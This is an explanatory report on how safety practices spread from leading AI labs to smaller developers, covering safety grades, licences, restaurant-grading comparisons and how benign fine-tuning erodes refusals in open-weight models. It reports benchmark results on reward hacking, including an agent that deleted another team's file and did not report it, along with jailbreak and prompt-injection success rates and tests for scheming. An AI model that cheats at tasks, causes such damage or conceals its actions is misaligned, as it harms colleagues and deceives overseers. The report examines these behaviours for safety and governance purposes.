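# How AI safety practices spread from leading labs to smaller developers

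## What safety practices are, who smaller developers are, and how practices reach them

AI safety practices are the steps a company takes to keep an AI system from causing harm. They cover how the company trains the system, what it tests before release, what it publishes, and what it does when something goes wrong. The systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, earned the highest published safety grades of 2026. All three train their models to refuse harmful requests, test them before release and publish much of what they find.

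Far more organisations build with AI than those three. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reported that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held 160,000 collections of generative AI files in January 2023 and 1.57 million by November 2024. Many are open-weight models, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A harmful answer does the same damage whichever company's product gives it, so it matters whether and how the leading labs' practices reach other developers.

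### The practices and their costs

Safety tuning is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to respond carefully to risky ones. A new model has learned only to continue text, so it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would a harmless request. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training shifts the model toward the kind they rate highly. Developers of the most advanced models nearly always add adversarial training, in which they write prompts that get around the refusals, known as "jailbreaks", and train the model to handle them. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from a crowd of participants.

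Testing for dangerous abilities measures what a model could help someone do if its refusals failed. The tests usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a score. Others rely on a red team, a group of people who attack the system and adapt as they go. A red team's findings depend on who is in it, how many rounds it gets and which tools the model can use, so a small team's failure to find problems in a short time is weak evidence of safety.

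Filters are separate programs that screen what a user sends and what the model returns, and block anything in a forbidden category. They work well against accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get through.

These measures are accompanied by model cards, which describe one model's uses, tests and limits, and safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans built from if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access or stop. Incident response covers what happens after release, including watching for misuse, closing accounts, reporting harm and repairing the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can give every user the repaired version at once, but one that has published the weights can't make people install it.

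Much of this work costs about the same whatever the developer's size. Testing whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen requires biologists, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The cost of writing a framework, assembling examples for safety tuning and keeping someone on call also depends little on the number of users. Filters, however, cost more as traffic grows because every request passes through them.

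Expertise is also scarce. Most AI development teams have no dedicated safety specialists, according to *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), which argues for easier testing tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the specialist non-profits and government institutes that evaluate advanced AI probably employ a few hundred people in total. Sharing tests would help, since a test costs little to run again once it is built. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs share evaluations and pool computing power for safety tests, partly to support smaller labs.

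### Three groups of smaller developers

"Smaller" refers here to a place in the industry more than to a headcount, and some of these developers belong to large corporations.

Other model trainers, such as Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, build their own general models outside the leading labs. In principle a trainer can carry out every practice itself, and only a trainer can keep dangerous material out of the original training data. But once a trainer publishes a model's weights, it loses the power to limit access, monitor use or withdraw the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, marks the safeguards that depend on this power. Because of its loss, the framework recommends that test results trigger caution at lower levels of ability than for a closed model.

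Model adapters take an existing model and train it further for their own purpose, which is called fine-tuning. A typical example is a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to write up medical notes. The model comes with the original developer's safety tuning, but the firm's own training can unintentionally erode that tuning.

Application builders make products that run on another company's model, usually over the internet, and do no training themselves. HubSpot, a business-software company, offers Breeze, a service that customers use to assemble AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools). Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HubSpot added PurpleLlama, a set of open safety tools from Meta, as a layer of protection and left the guardrails for particular agents to its customers. The index surveyed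 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all ran on models from the leading labs. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document that covered the agent as well as the underlying model, and all four came from leading labs. The survey did not include lesser-known products, whose developers may well disclose less about safety.

| Practice | Other model trainers | Model adapters | Application builders |
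|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | Do it themselves | Receive it, then add to it or erode it | Receive it |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Do them, if they can find the experts | Can test their own version | Can test the product, but rely on the supplier for the model |
| Filters | Can run them on their own service | Can run them on their own service | Often receive some, and can add more |
| Model cards and frameworks | Write them | Can document their changes, but need the original card for the rest | Can document the product, but need the supplier's card for the model |
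| Incident response | Full control, except over downloaded copies | Control over copies they run | Can switch off the product, but cannot repair the model |

### How a practice can spread

Technical inheritance requires the least of the smaller firm, which gets the supplied model's safety tuning without having to decide anything. How much protection it gets depends on how the model is supplied. François and colleagues note that most closed models offered over the internet come with some filters built in, while a developer who downloads an open model has to find and fit its own from tools that often do not work together. A weakness in a popular model also passes to every product built on it.

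A licence, the contract attached to a model or service, spreads practices by making them a condition of use. It often includes an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the developer forbids. A supplier that runs the model itself can watch for violations and cut off a customer, but a developer that has published a model's weights may never learn who broke the terms.

Regulation turns a practice into a legal duty. The duty may govern how a firm operates, or it may require approval, which is government permission that a product or producer needs before sale. Lawmakers often exempt small firms through a size threshold, a level of revenue, staff or computing power below which the duty does not apply. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires only a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework.

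Under liability law, a court can order a firm to pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to take care. That reason is weaker for a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A precaution that removes the risk is worth up to $500,000 to society. But a firm with $1 million in assets and no insurance can lose only that $1 million, so the precaution is worth only $10,000 to its owners.

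Companies with an established name have a reason to protect it. François and colleagues consider reputation a key motive for safety work wherever regulation is missing or unsettled. This motive is presumably weaker for a firm nobody has heard of, which can also close and reopen under another name.

The remaining channel is the conditions that other companies set. A buyer requirement is a safety standard that a customer imposes on its supplier as a condition of purchase. A gatekeeper is a company that others need in order to reach customers, such as a model supplier, a shop or an app store, and it can also set conditions. The best evidence on AI start-ups predates today's chatbots. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, surveyed 225 of them in early 2021. Those that shared data with a large technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely to have written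 ethical principles, and were also more likely to have turned down business because of them. Impink (2024) again found a positive link in a later survey of 376 start-ups. Neither result shows that the large firms caused the difference, since they may prefer partners that already have principles. Only 6% of the start-ups approached for the first survey replied, and 8% for the second. The principles also dealt mainly with bias and privacy, which are very different risks from biological weapons.

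Similarly, in the survey of agents, Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework for 10 of the 30 products, but only five lacked a certificate or other recognised standard for matters such as data security. A plausible reason is that business customers routinely ask software suppliers for such certificates.

### Three tests of adoption

A smaller firm can publish a safety practice on its website without following it, so each case raises three separate questions: whether the firm has adopted the practice on paper, whether its product behaves accordingly, and whether the practice lasts when nobody is checking.

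Safety practices are easiest to examine when they are written down. By December 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Google, Microsoft and little-known firms such as Lawise and Open Hippo. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one and sorts their contents into nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting development. The frameworks of the three leading labs contain all nine. The framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, contains five, and that of Cohere, a Canadian model trainer, contains four. Size does not fully explain the difference, because the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, also contains all nine.

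*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, by the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two kinds of "decoupling". In the first, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it. In the second, which they consider more common and more consequential, the organisation follows the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. A company that runs a filter every day, but whose chatbot still gives dangerous advice, has the second problem. The second test therefore checks the product rather than the firm's procedures.

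In the start-up survey, about 58% of the firms had principles, but 23% had turned down business because of them and 21% had dropped training data. This gap doesn't prove hypocrisy, since a firm may never have faced a situation in which following its principles required a sacrifice. Bessen and colleagues found that more than half of the firms with principles had made some sacrifice for them.

Evidence on the third test is the hardest to get, because it has to come from surprise inspections, leaks, lawsuits or outsiders who test the product unannounced. Safety frameworks have no standard external audit. In an interview for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming, one practitioner said that regulators were unlikely to single out their company, so it put shareholders first and aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry. One remark doesn't show how common this attitude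 is, but a firm that holds it will do just enough to be more compliant than its most careless competitor.

### Why compare AI with drugs, supplements and food

Makers of generic drugs, dietary supplements and food have long faced similar problems, and their decades of inspections, recalls and court cases offer lessons. Buyers in these industries cannot easily judge quality. A patient cannot see whether a tablet holds the right dose, just as a parent who tries a chatbot for ten minutes learns little about how it would answer a child in distress. Careful producers therefore struggle to charge for their care, and careless ones can undercut them. There are also many small producers, which makes it hard for inspectors to check them all. Harm is hard to trace because it could have other causes. Someone who falls ill days after a meal has eaten many other things since, and someone who comes to harm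 after months of talking to a chatbot usually had other troubles too.

The comparison with food safety is weaker on measurement, because a food laboratory can count bacteria and compare the result with a legal limit, while AI safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

Software also costs nothing to copy. A manufacturer can try to recall a contaminated batch, which is finite, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Websites can take down their copies to deter casual users. But good safety practices are just as easy to copy. A small meat plant has to buy its own equipment and train its own staff, while an application builder gets the benefit of a leading lab's safety tuning as soon as it connects to the lab's model. In this respect, the comparison with older industries probably makes small AI developers look worse off than they are.

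Users can also alter software. A pill normally reaches the patient unchanged, but anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model, and some people do so to remove its refusals. Drugs and food are therefore better evidence of how small firms respond to rules, courts and customers than of what happens to a product after it leaves the firm.

National borders also matter less for software. Customs officers can hold a crate of tablets at a port, but few countries can stop a file at the border. Even when a rule binds every developer in one country, its residents can still download a model from another.

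## Public safety grades for AI companies and restaurants

When buyers can't judge safety for themselves, someone with better access can judge it and publish a grade. If customers prefer companies with good grades, spending on safety becomes worthwhile, and companies with poor grades have a reason to copy the better ones. Restaurants in Los Angeles have displayed such grades since 1998, and a few AI companies have received them since November 2024.

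### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grades for AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth edition, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

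| Company | Overall score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | No |
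| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | No |

The letters exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a D- by 0.05.

The three leading labs are furthest ahead of the other six companies in risk assessment, information sharing and governance. Converting the domain letters back into numbers gives a gap of about two points in each, the distance from a C to an F. In risk assessment, for example, the leading labs test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, bring in outside testers and pay bounties to people who find faults. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek (another Chinese company) or Mistral (a French one).

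The gap shrinks to about 1.4 points in current harms, the domain that most directly concerns how the products behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected, while lawsuits over suicides and self-harm counted against OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The gap is narrowest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people, but only because the leading labs also did badly, with none getting above a D+.

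This pattern suggests that the leading labs are further ahead in what they document than in how their products behave. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it can't verify their claims. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will look much like one that doesn't test at all. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers more to credit, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

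The grades also depend on the reviewers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. A panel with other priorities might, for instance, give less weight to existential safety. That would probably raise the failing companies' grades somewhat, but the test results would still be missing.

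### Whether the grades change conduct

Eight companies received letter grades in both December 2025 and July 2026. Only Meta's grade rose, while four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. The two editions aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use and one reviewer joined the panel. Still, the results count against the idea that public grades lead companies to improve.

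Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the best evidence that grading works. The company published a fuller safety framework, ran more internal tests, commissioned more external ones and extended its bounties to cover faults that could lead to catastrophe, all changes of the kind the Index rewards. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the law may explain as much of Meta's improvement as the grade does.

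xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children on a large scale. They also found that nothing in the company's safety framework connected a breached danger threshold to a decision about release. For the first time since the first edition, xAI didn't return the survey. A company that dislikes its grade can simply stop cooperating with the graders, which a restaurant can't do with a health inspector.

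Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. Answering a questionnaire is a much smaller step than delaying a product, however. Tegmark is in a position to hear about companies' internal discussions, but he also has an interest in the Index's success.

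### The leaders' weakened pledges

A small developer that copied the leading labs' safety frameworks today would adopt weaker commitments than it would have a few years ago. The earlier frameworks included a commitment to pause if a model came near a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, whatever competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped that commitment.

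Anthropic used to promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it only to consider pausing, under conditions that depend on competitors. OpenAI's safety framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

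The argument for such conditions is reasonable, since a careful lab that stops alone may only lose its customers to a careless one that builds the dangerous model anyway. But if every company may relax when a competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The effect on smaller developers would be worse, because a company near the bottom of the market can nearly always point to a rival that does less. A copied framework with this exemption would rarely constrain it.

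Between 2024 and 2026, all three leading labs and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use. Some safety practices never became standard even among the leading labs. None of the nine companies had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

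In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then called for a slowdown in September, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A smaller developer could copy a promise to stop alone, but not a call for everyone to slow down.

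### Company size and open weights

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are all known for open-weight models, which is a likelier explanation for the low grades than a shortage of money. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies, and Meta employs far more people than Anthropic. Mistral made a version of the open-weight argument to Axios, saying that the Index penalises open models, whose business users can add whatever controls they need.

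Mistral is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from fine-tuning the safeguards away, which a company can hardly do once it has published its weights. But Mistral also failed in governance and had no published safety framework, and publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from writing a framework or protecting whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish weights, did much better than Mistral on current harms.

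Direct tests of models separate the two explanations better than company grades do. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for security flaws, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The firm keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and it collects new jailbreaks through public competitions with cash prizes.

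One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system by cheating instead of doing the job. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran every variant five times. In one run, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

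| Models | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

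The open models did worse than most of the closed ones, but the two worst results came from closed models, one of them from a leading lab. Models from the same company could also differ widely. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so Google DeepMind's C in the Index would do little to help a customer choose between them. Small differences in the table mean less, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

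Rankings also change with the hazard. In tests of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. The least resistant was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the chipmaker Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world. Attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded against it 94.3% of the time.

Nemotron was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November competition, in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models. About 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

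Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is building more benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan gave Nvidia's model low scores, which is some reassurance that the commercial relationship hasn't biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

Closed models can differ just as much in how well they resist giving dangerous help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading closed models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers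 already use, so the weaker companies could meet it without inventing anything.

Open weights do seem to bring a disadvantage of their own. In the DecodingTrust-Agent tests of May 2026, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did much worse than the company's closed models. The comparison is useful because the developer is the same, but the open model is also less capable than OpenAI's flagships, which may explain part of the difference. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability but far behind them in safety.

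Closed models usually come with filters that open ones often lack, which probably explains some of this. But filters wouldn't do much to stop an agent from cheating at an ordinary task, so the open models' poor results on reward hacking more likely come from how their developers trained them. Other developers could improve on that training without closing their weights.

### A newer lab's tests before release

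Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, is one newer developer that has adopted much of the leading labs' testing. It released two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and described its checks in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and their ability to apply it. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, which can show whether a model refuses too little or too much. These prompts were in 17 languages and included text, images and audio.

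Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected it was being tested. Thinking Machines Lab also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. This is arguably the most important test for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it.

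On paper, this goes further than several much older companies have. The Index didn't grade Thinking Machines, so a bad grade can't have prompted the work. Murati's background suggests that safety practices also spread when people leave a leading lab and bring them to a new company. Outside testers help too, because a new company can hire FAR.AI or Apollo Research far faster than it can build its own teams.

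The company judged the release by whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely, partly because Inkling's results in the internal tests were similar to theirs. That standard is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least safe open model on the market becomes the benchmark for the next one, much as the leading labs' new exemptions tie their caution to their competitors'. Thinking Machines Lab partly recognises the problem. It says that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it proposes to release riskier models in stages, starting with monitored access.

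### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles restaurants

Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades to restaurants in January 1998, after a television investigation showed filthy kitchens. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100 and gave it a card to display near its entrance, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after the grade cards appeared and that their revenue began to depend on their grades. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and concluded that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. The study became a standard example of how disclosure can make a market safer.

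Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen without grade cards. They ran the same analysis on neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading and found the same apparent benefit.

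Their work removes the main evidence that the cards prevented illness, though it doesn't prove that the cards had no effect. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence of safety, since scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous or because restaurants fix only what inspectors check. An AI company can likewise improve its grade by publishing a better framework without changing how its chatbot behaves.

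Even so, the cards had advantages that the AI Safety Index lacks. A diner saw the card at the door, when it was still easy to eat somewhere else. The Index appears about twice a year as a long report, and a parent choosing a homework app will probably never see it. The parent may not know which company's model the app runs on. A single letter for a whole company also combines whistleblower policies with resistance to jailbreaks, so a parent can't learn from it how the app treats a child in distress.

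Los Angeles inspectors could also enter the kitchen, and they visited small restaurants as well as large chains. The Index's reviewers work mostly from what companies choose to publish, and they cover nine of the best-known companies that train AI models. They don't grade a firm that fine-tunes a model for medical notes or sells a companion chatbot to a few thousand people, so such a firm has no rating to maintain.

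Grades may still influence such firms when they choose which model to buy. Like a diner choosing a restaurant, an application builder can compare several suppliers, and it can often switch between them with modest changes to its software. Test results for individual models, such as Gray Swan's, are more useful for that choice than a grade for the company behind them. If builders favoured models that resist jailbreaks and rarely cheat, suppliers would have a commercial reason to improve, and the builders' own users would benefit without seeing a grade. This depends on builders caring about safety as well as price and ability, and a builder that expects no complaints, lawsuits or lost sales has little reason to pay more for a safer model.

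## Open-weight models: what adapted copies inherit and what licences require

A developer that downloads and adapts an open-weight model has to maintain its copy itself, whereas an application builder's supplier can keep repairing the model.

Ashby Support, an invented company, has ten employees who answer questions from customers of online furniture shops. It wants a chatbot that writes like its best staff. It downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, fine-tunes it on a few thousand old conversations about late deliveries and missing screws, and runs the result on a rented server.

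### What comes with the download

Meta trained the refusals into the weights, so Ashby gets them without doing anything. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

Ashby does have to pick the right file, because developers often publish a model both with and without safety tuning. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested both versions of a smaller Meta model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a 100-point safety scale. The version without safety tuning scored about 17 points lower.

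Ashby runs its copy of the model without Meta's staff or computers, so it has to do its own monitoring and repairs. If Meta learns of a new jailbreak and publishes a better model, Ashby has to notice, download the new version and repeat its fine-tuning. If a customer tells the chatbot that she wants to die, nobody at Meta will know, and Ashby will find out only if it has arranged for someone to check.

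Meta's test results don't fully cover Ashby's chatbot. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer tests one version of a model, and the results may not hold for copies that other people have changed. Many supporters of open models reject their argument for keeping the most capable models off public download, but the measurements support their point about changed copies.

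### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight open-weight models. They trained each copy on only 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets, usually with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then gave every copy 288 harmful requests and used an AI judge to decide whether it had complied. In 84 of the 138 copies, the compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model.

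| Model | Original | After training on general instructions or coding | After training on maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0% to 59.0% | 0.3% to 1.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3% to 33.7% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2% to 21.9% | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Mistral's Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2% to 91.7% | 21.9% to 28.1% |

The table shows how often LoRA copies of four of the models complied with harmful requests. Training on general instructions increased compliance most. When asked how to rob a bank, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way gave the start of a plan, whereas the model still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

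None of the datasets consisted of customer-service conversations. In Ashby's examples, people ask all sorts of questions and get willing answers. These look more like general instructions than maths problems, so Ashby should probably expect some loss of safety. Maths data isn't reliably safe either, since training on it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same maths dataset that barely affected it in Cao and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different procedures, which may explain the disagreement, but a small firm can't tell in advance which result to expect from its own.

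Chance also affects compliance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with different random settings, and compliance typically differed by 5 points across the three, but by as much as 26. Ashby could therefore test one version, retrain a month later with the same method and put a noticeably worse chatbot online. Retraining all the weights did more harm than using LoRA, with compliance reaching between 41% and 84% in the two models retrained this way.

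The most likely reason for the loss is that the training data contains no examples of the model refusing. Ashby's staff never had to turn down a request for a bomb recipe, so their old conversations teach the model only to answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and can be recovered.

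Measurements by Cao and colleagues fit this account. They built a simple detector that used the original model's internal activity to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and applied it unchanged to the copies. At the end of the user's request, the detector worked as well on every copy as on the original, including the copy that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last step before the answer began, the copies' internal activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones, and this shift was larger in copies that complied more. So the copies still encoded that a request was harmful, but this led to a refusal less often. The study doesn't establish that the shift causes the compliance, since both could result from some other change during training.

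The problem also affects models that process speech and other sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning them on harmless data could raise the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. But the researchers chose harmless recordings that resembled harmful ones, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical firm would see.

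How much the loss matters depends on who is using the chatbot. Volunteers publish many copies with the safety tuning deliberately removed, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Someone planning a crime therefore has little need for a furniture shop's chatbot. Ashby's ordinary customers are more exposed, because they didn't choose a model with weakened safety tuning and have no reason to suspect they are using one.

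### Cheap repairs

The copies still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so restoring their refusals may take far less work than the original safety tuning did. Han and Takahashi tested a method that needs no further training. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through an original model, calculated the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets, and used that difference to adjust the weights of fine-tuned copies. For a small model, the calculation takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor, and developers can then apply the same adjustment to any copy of that model.

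The researchers tried the repair on eight public versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Meta's safety-tuned original scored 55.8 out of 100 for safety. The eight versions averaged 50.9 before the repair and 59.3 after it. One rival method improved safety somewhat less and made the models far more likely to refuse harmless requests, which would be a serious fault in customer service.

The average safety loss before the repair was only about 5 points, and four public versions of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no loss on average. Public copies may have lost less safety than Cao and colleagues' experiments suggest. But Han and Takahashi chose their models by hand and included some that people had deliberately made unsafe, so the averages don't describe the typical public copy. They also gave every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden part of the loss. Ashby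 could add such an instruction to its own chatbot at no cost.

For now, a firm that applied the repair would still need to check the model afterwards. Three of the eight Llama versions got worse overall once the researchers also counted help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general knowledge. On four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the model Ashby uses, the average gain in safety was only 1.3 points. The scoring is also uncertain. Three AI judges labelled the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss.

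Preventing the damage may work better than repairing it. *RefusalGuard* describes a way of fine-tuning that protects the parts of a model's internal structure involved in refusals. After training on maths problems, models fine-tuned this way kept far more of their safety than models given ordinary LoRA training, and they remained competitive at maths. But a firm won't look for such a method unless it knows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. An ordinary test of a customer-service chatbot won't reveal this, because the chatbot still answers customers' questions well.

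Testing for the loss is much easier than testing for dangerous abilities, which can require biologists. To find out whether its chatbot has become more willing to help a burglar, Ashby could run a few hundred published harmful requests through the original and fine-tuned models and compare the answers. Cao and colleagues' detector would take even less work, since it doesn't need to generate answers to rank several copies of the same model by how much their refusals have weakened. Ashby would need to make the comparison routinely because results vary so much from one training run to the next.

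### Free filters and shared tools

A separate filter helps a company like Ashby because fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change the filter, which can still stop a dangerous answer after the chatbot's own refusals have weakened.

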